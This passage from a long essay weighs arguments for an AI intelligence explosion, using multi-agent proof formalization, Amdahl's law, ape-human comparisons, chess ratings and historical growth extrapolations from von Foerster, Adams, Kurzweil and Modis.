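Neither project shows that a population of agents could have invented these proofs. Anthropic makes the same point about its own result, where the new part is the checking. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks the result tells us a lot about formalization but nothing about mathematics. The classification took decades to invent, in what Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* calls an intergenerational and international collaboration. Axiom's 24 days aren't comparable to those decades, because Axiom was formalizing a proof that already existed.

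It is fairer to compare the agents with people who did the same kind of work. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that fifteen people took six years to formalize a single theorem from the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem. By that standard, the agents were far faster.

AI can also produce new mathematics. According to Anthropic, it did so in recent work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Such results are evidence of what AI can invent, but they don't show how much adding more agents helps.

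A collective brain must also leave behind something that its successors can use. Buzzard is optimistic about this, calling the products of automatic formalization "robust enough to be built upon". Claude's own assessment, published by Anthropic, is less favorable. Around 40% of the theorem statements are exact copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib required changes to about a quarter of the proof files. The proof as it stands would not qualify for inclusion in Mathlib, partly because people can't read it as mathematics. That may not hinder later agents, and they could probably tidy it up, but the agents that wrote the proof were much better at accumulating results than at organizing them.

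### Work that has to wait

Both projects used dozens of agents, whereas Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. In an earlier essay, Naam also doubted that recursive self-improvement would soon lead to a fast takeoff. Naam mostly disputes the more expansive claims of the big AI companies and doesn't dismiss the technology itself.

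Serial work is a good reason for doubt. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the work cannot be split up. The Fermat project used about six billion tokens of output. On Chan and colleagues' figures, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate that many in under a minute, but the project took 11 days. More agents might have shortened it, but they could hardly have finished in a minute.

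The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out the general limit in 1967. If a fraction s of a job is serial and N workers share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 days, including ten days of work that can't be split among agents. Ten agents would need 19 days, a hundred would need just under 11, and a million would need slightly more than ten. When a tenth of the work can't be split, no number of agents can make the job more than ten times faster. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time agents spend coordinating.

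FormaTheoria, a system developed mainly at Tsinghua University, has formalized four theorems on the way to the classification. 韩 reports that running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, at most 24% of that work was serial. The share may be much lower, because the speed-up also depends on how many tasks ran at once.

Proofs are unusual in that agents can work on dependent steps at the same time. One agent can prove theorem B on the assumption that theorem A is true, while another is still trying to prove A. Prove2Me makes use of this by checking each proof only against the statements of the theorems it relies on. The longest chain of dependencies in FormaTheoria's work had 458 levels, but the agents didn't have to prove them in order. When they proved the last open statement on August 17, the Fermat proof was complete within seconds because they had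 already done the later steps.

This worked as well as it did because Wiles and others had already established a route. The agents had to write the intermediate statements themselves, and some were false, but they knew roughly which theorems to aim for. In original research, nobody knows in advance whether A is true or useful, so more of the work has to wait. The two formalization projects are therefore close to a best case for large populations.

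Defenders can reasonably reply that Amdahl's limit applies to a single job, and science contains many. A million agents could work on thousands of problems at once and transform total output, even if no single problem were solved much sooner. Faster agents would also shorten the serial part of each job. But this reply works better for science in general than for an intelligence explosion. In Good's argument, each machine must exist before it can design the next, so the generations come in sequence, and extra agents help only with the parts of each step that they can divide among themselves.

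### Copies of the same model

People who work together have had different teachers, jobs and failures, whereas a thousand copies of one model have all had the same training. Experiments suggest that even different models resemble each other. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest described time as a weaver. An extra agent adds little to invention if it has the same idea as the others.

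The models also make similar mistakes. In a study published the same year, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one standard set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so mixing models from several suppliers may help less than one would hope.

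The main advantage of having many reviewers shrinks when they make similar mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a given kind of error 10% of the time. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they will all miss it once in ten cases, however many reviewers there are.

The agents in the Fermat project fell somewhere in between. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about in general terms. Both were Claude, but their different approaches to the statement were enough to expose the error. Other agents' checks had caught several false statements earlier in the run. The duplicated lemmas are weak evidence of how alike the agents were, because each proof was written in isolation and any team working that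 way would have repeated itself.

Agents that think alike are less of a problem in mathematics, because a proof checker such as Lean will reject an invalid proof however many agents believe it. Most other subjects have no such checker, so a shared mistake could spread through the whole population. Even in mathematics, a checker cannot supply an idea that none of the agents has had. Developers can try to increase variety by giving agents different instructions, tools and information, but how much of the variety of a human research community they can reproduce is an open question.

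### An intelligence explosion without a single mind

Some researchers think the idea of a lone machine improving itself was a mistake. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of one titanic mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that human intelligence is already collective and that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization. They expect the next leap to involve many AI systems closely tied to people. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) trace the same pattern back to the first multicellular organisms and suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents.

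The precedents are suggestive, but there are only a handful, and they may have had a cause that no longer applies. Nobody could enlarge a human brain or copy its contents into another, so people who wanted to do more had to cooperate. AI developers can also train a bigger model. If that is cheaper than organizing thousands of smaller ones, the next step could be less social than the previous ones. The network scientist Petter Holme raises another difficulty in a friendly reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). Groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent, so connecting the agents is not enough to make them clever.

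Even if Evans and colleagues are right, their account removes only the single mind from the older picture, and Good's feedback loop doesn't need one. A society of agents that designed better agents, which then formed a more capable society, would satisfy his argument as well as one ultraintelligent machine. In that sense, the social account repairs the argument for an intelligence explosion by removing its dependence on a single individual.

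The agents' reliance on people is harder to reconcile with Good, who assumed that machines would improve without human help. If people remain necessary, they become the serial part of the work. If a tenth of the work has to proceed at human speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster, which would be a remarkable acceleration but not a runaway one. It is still uncertain how large the human share will be. Axiom's agents needed a blueprint, engineers and a new idea from mathematicians, whereas Anthropic's agents, once they had a suitable platform and a known proof to follow, needed very little human help for 11 days.

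## Does the step from apes to humans show what comes after humans?

The human brain must explain some of the difference between people and apes, even if people also needed large populations and knowledge passed down over generations. Many believers in a singularity think the brain explains most of it. They argue that if a modest change in an ape's brain led to civilization, a further change of similar size could put AI as far above people as people are above apes.

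In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom compares Kanzi, a bonobo who learned about 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Witten's brain is larger and may have some useful differences in its wiring. Bostrom thinks the differences can't be very complicated, because only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. He concludes that everything people have achieved depends on some relatively minor changes, and that further changes could have enormous consequences.

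The step from apes to humans shows that a small change in a brain can have large effects, but one example doesn't show that the next change will. Heating water from 99°C to 101°C turns it into steam, but heating it another two degrees only makes the steam slightly hotter. The change from apes to humans was also small in the sense of being quick by the standards of evolution, and nobody knows how to convert generations of apes into improvements in software.

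In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for a trend in the same history. Human ancestors took very roughly two million years to develop from the small-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and very roughly another two million to become *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky argues that the second step should have taken far longer than the first if improvements to the brain had been getting much harder to find. He also expects an intelligent designer to do better than natural selection, because natural selection has no foresight and worked in much the same way throughout.

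Yudkowsky's second clue is the size of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a brain becomes more efficient, it can do the same thinking with less tissue. Human ancestors' brains instead grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky attributes most of the improvement to better organization, because evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly. He infers that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more hardware. An AI that improved itself would also get better at making improvements, which natural selection did not, so he expects it to make similar gains faster and faster.

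The fossil record is less clear than this suggests. If the collective-brain theory is right, larger brains paid off partly because there was more and more to learn from other people, and fossils can't separate that effect from the benefits of larger brains alone. Yudkowsky himself points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, so selection for size seems to have stopped. He suggests that extra intelligence may stop producing more children while still producing more science, and notes that von Neumann had only one child. That is reasonable, but it means the fossil record reflects success at reproduction, which is a poor guide to success at research.

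### From zero to one

Vinding objects that the step from apes to humans can't happen twice. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that builds on itself, whereas humans have both. People went from having no physics to predicting the motions of the planets, and a superintelligence could only make those predictions slightly more accurate. No one can discover evolution by natural selection a second time, either.

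The timing also counts against the analogy. Skulls from about 300,000 years ago already held brains within the modern range of sizes, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Vinding thinks that early humans could have learned modern science if someone had taught it to them. The gap between Kanzi and Witten therefore overstates the effect of the brain, because it includes everything that culture added later. Brain shape kept changing until perhaps 35,000 years ago, so the brain's wiring may have improved late, but still long before the first physicist.

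This delay casts doubt on another of Bostrom's arguments. In a passage that organism.earth quotes, he says that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization, since they filled that niche by getting there first. But if human brains were good enough for tens of thousands of years before civilization began, its start may have depended on something else, such as larger populations or the stable climate that followed the last ice age. Intelligence well above the human level may still be possible. Yudkowsky offers more direct evidence for this, such as most people's inability to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

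Yudkowsky considered the zero-to-one objection seven years before Vinding published it. He accepts that no single brain could have discovered and used electricity, and that the ability to accumulate knowledge may be largely a one-time gain. But he thinks brains and communication depend on each other. In his view, chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

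He also doubts that humans are far past the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills, like thousands of "mutually telepathic Einsteins". He acknowledges that the first 1% of sharing might be worth more than the other 99%, but replies that the gains that followed the printing press, which only improved on writing, seem to have been larger than those from writing itself.

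That reply exposes the weak point in Vinding's argument, the assumption that the first step matters more than later ones. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds. Nobody can repeat the step from no aeroplanes to one aeroplane, but almost everything that makes aviation important came afterwards, through what Vinding would call merely quantitative improvements. The zero-to-one objection gives good reason to doubt that AI will differ from people in the same way that people differ from chimpanzees, but it doesn't limit how large the difference could be.

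Some people also use the analogy to suggest that life after a singularity would be as incomprehensible to people as human politics is to a chimpanzee. Vinding answers that people, unlike chimpanzees, have general theories that apply to minds and machines of any size. Naam's example is a computer as large as the solar system, whose maximum computing power people could work out from the laws of physics. But knowing a system's limits isn't enough to predict what it will do. A club chess player knows all the rules and can predict that they will lose to the world champion, but not how. Human affairs could become unpredictable in the same way, even if people understood the relevant physics perfectly.

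### Toddlers and apes

If humans were simply more intelligent than apes, they should do better at every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children too young to have been influenced by school. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks involved the physical world, such as tracking a reward as it moved between hiding places, and others involved understanding or learning from someone else.

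| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better overall than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and they were much worse at using a stick. They did better at dealing with other people, above all at copying a solution that someone had shown them. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. But the children were also better at some physical tasks that involved hidden causes, so the researchers mention another possible explanation, that humans are better at reasoning about anything they can't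 see, including other people's thoughts.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such comparisons are unfair to the apes. The apes in this study were 3 to 21 years old, lived in sanctuaries and did the tests in enclosures. The children had spent their whole lives among people who pointed at things and handed them over. In another team's earlier study of pointing, the only two apes with a comparable upbringing did about as well as the children.

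This is a serious criticism of the claim that evolution alone produced the difference, but the setting can't easily explain the whole pattern, since it should have hurt the apes on the physical tasks too. Experience with human gestures is a more plausible explanation, because it would matter mainly in the social tasks. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that even the human habit of attending to others may come from infancy, because babies can't move around for months and so watch their caregivers, while young chimpanzees go off and explore. If so, part of Bostrom's minor change may have been in how the body develops.

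Brain size is also a poor guide to scores on tests like these. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports similar abilities in a bird whose brain weighs about 15 grams.

Comparing toddlers with apes can't settle how adult humans differ from apes, because general reasoning may develop later. But if the main human advantage at the start of life is learning from others, the step from apes to humans mostly shows what happened when a species became good at absorbing culture. Language models already absorb more culture than any person could, and the comparison with apes provides little evidence about what extra intelligence would add to that.

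### Is the human level a threshold?

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) says that going from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take much less time than reaching the human level. Walsh asks why that level should matter. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans are closely related to apes, and Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special either. People also vary in intelligence, so it is unclear whether a machine would need to exceed the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived.

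Some defenders answer that humans are special because they alone can design new intelligence, but Walsh's charge that they assume what they set out to prove applies here too. Being the only species that can do something is no reason to think it can do a much harder version. Beavers, for example, are the only rodents that build large dams, but that does not mean they could build a hydroelectric dam.

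The charge succeeds against that defence, but the human level matters for a simpler reason. Humans currently do most of the thinking in AI research, so machines need to match the field as a whole before they can take over from it. If another species had invented AI, its level would matter for the same reason. But this does not show whether progress would speed up after the machines took over.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, bases a different reply on the Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows simple rules and never runs out of memory. The thesis is that such machines can compute exactly what a person could compute by following rules with unlimited time and paper. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, and Yampolskiy argues that human intelligence is therefore equivalent to a very special kind of machine.

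The reply is weak because the thesis leaves out how long anything takes. Yudkowsky had already rejected a threshold of this kind. Someone who can't understand linear algebra could, given endless time and paper, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse would meet the same standard. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers have had this universality since the 1940s, and it did not set off an intelligence explosion.

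The reply could even backfire. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences. If the Church–Turing thesis made human intelligence special in that way, no mind could surpass humans as humans surpass apes.

Yampolskiy also quotes an earlier admission that human-level intelligence may not be enough. People have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but they don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Improving a system doesn't always require fully understanding it, though. AI developers have greatly improved their models by trial and measurement without fully understanding how they work.

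*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites a better answer from the physicist Max Tegmark. Evolution determines the body and behaviour of a bacterium. People can change their behaviour by learning, but they are largely stuck with the brains they were born with. An AGI could redesign its hardware as well as its software. That is an advantage over apes and humans, and a reason to expect that AI won't stop at the human level. But engineers could already redesign the hardware and software of a chess computer in 1970, so the advantage doesn't make the human level a tipping point.

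### How wide is the human range?

Bostrom argues in his talk that if the whole distance from apes to humans is small, the distance between one human and another must be tiny. He predicts that AI will take many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and more again to reach the "village idiot", but that it will not stop at human level and will pass Witten moments later.

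Vinding tests this idea on chess, where the Elo system rates players by their results against each other. If one player's rating is *d* points below another's, the weaker player can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A beginner has a rating of around 300 and a novice around 800. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600, against whom Carlsen would score roughly 1.6% of the points. On these figures, nearly 2,600 points separate a beginner from the best human, and only about 700 separate the best human from perfection. Bostrom's picture would suggest the reverse.

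Vinding takes the history of chess programs as further evidence that the human range is wide, and it seems to support that claim. According to Vinding, computers could first beat a novice in the 1950s, but they did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Their computing power grew about a millionfold in those four decades.

The ceiling is the less convincing part of this evidence, because it depends on the game. Good players can usually force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a bright child already plays it as well as any superintelligence could. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about checkers, which researchers have solved. Strong chess players also draw many games, which keeps their ratings close together. Vinding accepts that chess is a limited example, and there is no reason to think that science has a ceiling just above the best scientists.

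The four decades are also a doubtful measure of how wide the human range is, because the time AI takes to cross it depends heavily on the method and the hardware. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and overtook the strongest existing program after four hours of training. It used thousands of specialized chips and built on decades of research, but the human range was no narrower than in 1997.

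The same thing has happened in mathematics on a larger scale. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American contest for pupils up to about 16, where a blank answer sheet would have scored 37.5. On the version for older pupils, GPT-4 scored 60. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, though they took up to three days on some of them. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. By the summer of 2026, AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1939.

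In little more than three years, therefore, AI went from doing mediocre schoolwork to solving research problems that had been too hard for professionals. The count starts in 2023 because the models of 2023 and 2026 belong to one line of development. Starting in 1956, when a program was proving theorems in logic, would make it seventy years, but that program could do little else.

The time AI takes to cross the human range in a skill probably depends more on how fast AI is improving than on how wide the range is. AI crossed the range faster in mathematics than in chess, even though the gap between a struggling pupil and a professional mathematician looks at least as large as the gap between a novice and a grandmaster. During the years of rapid progress in mathematics, developers spent far more on computing and learned to train models on long chains of reasoning with answers that a computer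 could check. The human range may well be as wide as Vinding thinks, but that is no longer a good reason to expect AI to take decades to cross it.

Bostrom's train comparison is not quite right either. Three years is more than a few moments, and the contests showed roughly how far AI had progressed along the way. AI also doesn't reach human level in every ability at once. The computer that beat Kasparov could not have followed a children's story. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so AI may not progress as quickly in subjects where answers are harder to check.

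## Do past accelerations show that acceleration will continue?

Three years of progress in mathematics is a short record. Henry Adams, Kurzweil and others have argued for a singularity from much longer records, some going back to the origin of life.

Extending a long trend into the future is ordinary inductive reasoning, and it often works. A trend that has continued through wars, depressions and several changes of technology will probably continue for another few years, even if nobody knows what causes it. Assuming that the growth rate will stay constant is no safer. World population grew by only about 0.04% a year before 1700, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), so anyone who expected that rate to continue for the next three centuries would have been very wrong. How far ahead one can trust a trend depends on the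 shape of the curve and on what produces it.

### Three ways to grow

A quantity x grows exponentially if it grows at a constant percentage rate a. In symbols, with x₀ for its size at the start,

dx/dt = ax, so x = x₀e^(at)

Each doubling takes the same time as the one before. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises with size. The simplest case is

dx/dt = bx², so x = 1/(b(T − t))

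where T is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. An S-curve starts out like an exponential but slows down as it approaches a ceiling M. The usual version is the logistic curve,

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/M), so x = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is now the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Suppose three quantities all start at 100 and at first grow by 2% a year, and that the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

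| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 165 | 200 | 162 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 213 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 248 |
| 100 | 739 | none | 506 |
| 200 | 5,460 | none | 904 |

Only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense. It doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the first 50 years. The exponential eventually becomes enormous, but it never reaches infinity and no point on it is special. Modis (2012) points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that changing the vertical scale of the graph moves the "knee" at which, according to Kurzweil, an exponential shoots upwards.

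A technological singularity requires only that change become too fast to predict, not that anything become infinite, so exponential growth could eventually produce one. But no point on an exponential curve marks when that happens, so anyone who relies on one has to say how much growth would be enough. A hyperbola does give a date, when its value becomes infinite, but no physical quantity can be infinite, so the formula must fail before then.

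The table also shows why it is hard to tell from early data whether a trend is exponential or S-shaped. After 49 years, the exponential is only 7% above the S-curve. In general, when an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. Errors of about 7% in the data can therefore hide the difference until the quantity reaches about a fifteenth of its ceiling.

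### Infinitely many people by November

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. They used 24 independent estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle, and this assumption leads to an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form a more effective coalition against nature, so it should grow faster in percentage terms. This is a close relative of the collective-brain theory. They wrote it as

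dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), so N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where N is the number of people, a₀, k and K are constants, and t₀ is doomsday. The best fit to the data was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

For 1960, the formula raises 66.87 (2026.87 minus 1960) to the power 0.99, which gives 64.1, and divides 179 billion by that to get 2.79 billion people. The results for other years are below, next to the actual figures from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

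| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Because the exponent is so close to 1, population under the formula doubles in about half the time left before doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time should have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

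According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), the hyperbolic formula followed the real figures closely until the late 1970s and did better than the forecasts of demographers, who kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs, in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), that the formula's accuracy began to falter later, around 1993.

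Both dates make sense, because the formula began to overestimate the growth rate well before it began to overestimate the total. On the World Bank's figures, real growth fell below the formula's rate in about 1975. But the formula's total was too low at that point, and didn't overtake the real one until about 1994. That year the formula gave almost exactly the right number of people, 5.6 billion, but it put growth at 3% a year when the true rate was about 1.5%. Someone who checked only the total in 1994 would have thought the formula was still very accurate.

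Population growth slowed because families got smaller. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first, especially among children, and population grows quickly. Birth rates then fall too, and growth slows. According to Our World in Data, the annual growth rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper came out. It is now 0.9%, and the United Nations expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. The coalition that was supposed to speed up growth brought medicine, schools and contraception, and people who had these chose to have fewer children.

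### How seriously to take Friday the 13th

The exact day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, which falls in mid-November. The paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way, which gives a range from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. Even with the latest of those dates, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 25 billion people for 2025, three times the actual number.

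The forecast was also conditional on growth continuing as before. Its arithmetic was correct, and a fallacy arises only if one ignores that condition. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026). In Rocha's account, the larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves. The original paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just over two children. Average family size has since fallen to roughly that level, mostly without anyone controlling it.

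Even so, the paper makes an argument that people still use seriously. It says that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Its own forecast needed to go only 4% beyond the last data point. But that 4% is measured in years, and the extrapolation is long when measured by population growth, because it requires as much growth as the whole record contains. On the paper's formula, population grew about 28-fold between the time of Christ and 1958, and it would have grown 28-fold again by the middle of 2024.

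Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards and found that it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. The conditions behind a curve may change just as much in the future, so projecting it forward calls for the same caution.

### Adams and the year 2025

Half a century before von Foerster, Henry Adams arrived at a similar date by a much stranger method. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909), he divided history into phases and assumed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17 years and an "ethereal" phase about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase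 ran until 2000 instead, the later phases would last about 20 and 4.5 years, which gives a date of about 2025.

The rule's result depends on the unit of time. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would last five years instead of 17. The phases also don't lead to a singularity. Adams got an end date only because he stopped the series. Repeated square roots of 300 approach 1, so every later phase would last a little over a year, and the series would never end.

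Adams's observation about coal was sounder, because world output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Twelve more doublings would have taken it to about three trillion tonnes a year by 2020, nearly three times the world's proven coal reserves. Actual output that year was about eight billion tonnes. Even in Adams's time, a geologist could have predicted that the doubling would have to stop.

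### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers far more than coal or population. His best-known chart in *The Singularity Is Near* runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The milestones fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present, so the intervals between them seem to have shrunk steadily for billions of years.

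The choice of milestones alone can produce a straight line on such a chart. Suppose a historian picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and others from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap between each event and the next is exactly 90% of the earlier event's age, so the first two gaps are 900,000 and 90,000 years. On two logarithmic axes these points form a straight line, whatever the events were. A historian will produce this pattern simply by finding as much to mention in the last century as in the nine centuries before it.

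Most people who write history list recent events more densely than older ones, since they know and care more about them. The trend line through the listed events also always points to the year in which someone drew up the list. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have found the intervals between events shrinking towards 1900.

Kurzweil had a lot of discretion in how he grouped inventions on the chart. He put the telephone, electricity and radio at a single point but gave the computer and the personal computer one each. If he had separated the first three and combined the two computers, progress would have seemed to slow down during the twentieth century.

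Kurzweil replied to this criticism with a second chart, which combines 15 lists of milestones from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists all show roughly the same slope. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to fit his argument, but it doesn't rule out that all 15 compilers paid more attention to recent times.

The charts contain some information, since milestones at equal intervals would have produced a flat line. People clearly invented more in the twentieth century than in the tenth, but the charts can't show how much of the slope comes from what happened and how much from how people recorded it.

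The real test of the trend is whether it continues after the date of the list. Modis, a physicist who had collected many of these lists, calculated that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century. AI made rapid progress that year, but it would be hard to argue that 2025 had more events on the scale of nuclear energy, antibiotics and the structure of DNA than the twentieth century did.

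### Do S-curves add up to an exponential?

Kurzweil has much better evidence for computing. He plotted how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money could buy, starting in about 1900. The improvement continued through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his count, the doubling time fell from about three years at the start of the century to about one year at the end. Even if the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, the quantity doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, but its growth soon becomes very fast.

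The record of progress in computing doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. It also lends some support to Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which looks far less eccentric in 2026 than it did in 2005. But the trend is less smooth than he suggests. In a 2007 history of computing, the economist William Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War, with much slower progress before it.

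Kurzweil uses the five technologies to answer the objection that all growth levels off. He agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one approaches its limit, people have a strong incentive to find another, and that the successive S-curves add up to an exponential.

A series of new technologies can sustain exponential growth, but only if each arrives on time and is bigger than the last in the right proportion. Suppose a new technology arrives every 20 years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. The total then grows tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year, which is exponential. If each technology instead adds the same amount as the one before, the total grows linearly. If each adds less than the last, the total may follow one large S-curve. In computing, the next technology has arrived on time and been big enough several times, which is evidence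 that this may happen again but doesn't guarantee it.

Modis argues that the small S-curves fit inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that there is a final ceiling but, unlike Modis, he thinks it is so far away that the singularity will come first.

Modis tries to estimate how far a technology is from its ceiling with a rule of thumb. He argues that a growth process can't have a serious impact on society until it reaches about 10% of its ceiling, much as rabbits can still eat a seedling that is less than a tenth of its final height. By this rule, a technology that already has a serious impact can grow only another seven- to fourteenfold, which is too little for a singularity. He supports the rule with American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population. But three examples are not many, and the rule assumes that a technology can't transform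 society while it is still a tiny fraction of its eventual size, which Kurzweil denies.

### A ceiling at 72%

Modis's S-curve forecasts also did badly. He wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. He predicted that it would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, and that in the rest of the world it would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. More than 90% of Americans and about three-quarters of the world's population now use the internet. Modis did expect much more growth in Africa, China and India once they had built the infrastructure, but he made no such exception for the United States.

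Internet use was bound to follow an S-curve, because it can't exceed 100%. Modis was right to use an S-curve, but he set the ceiling too low. A temporary pause in growth looks much like the top of an S-curve, and the formula can't distinguish between them, but knowing why growth had slowed would have helped. People who had no use for a desktop computer bought smartphones, and Modis's curve didn't account for them because he had fitted it to the desktop era.

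Modis's other examples have fared little better. In 2012, when the largest Intel processors had about three billion transistors, he expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip from 2021, had 57 billion. American oil output had been falling for most of the time since 1970, which seemed to support his curve for oil. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2023 output was well above the old record. This is the kind of second S-curve that Kurzweil describes, and few people expected one in the oil industry.

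World population is the exception. An S-curve fits it very well from 1900 on, including the years since Modis wrote, while von Foerster's hyperbola failed completely. So neither kind of curve describes growth in general.

### Two million years of economic growth

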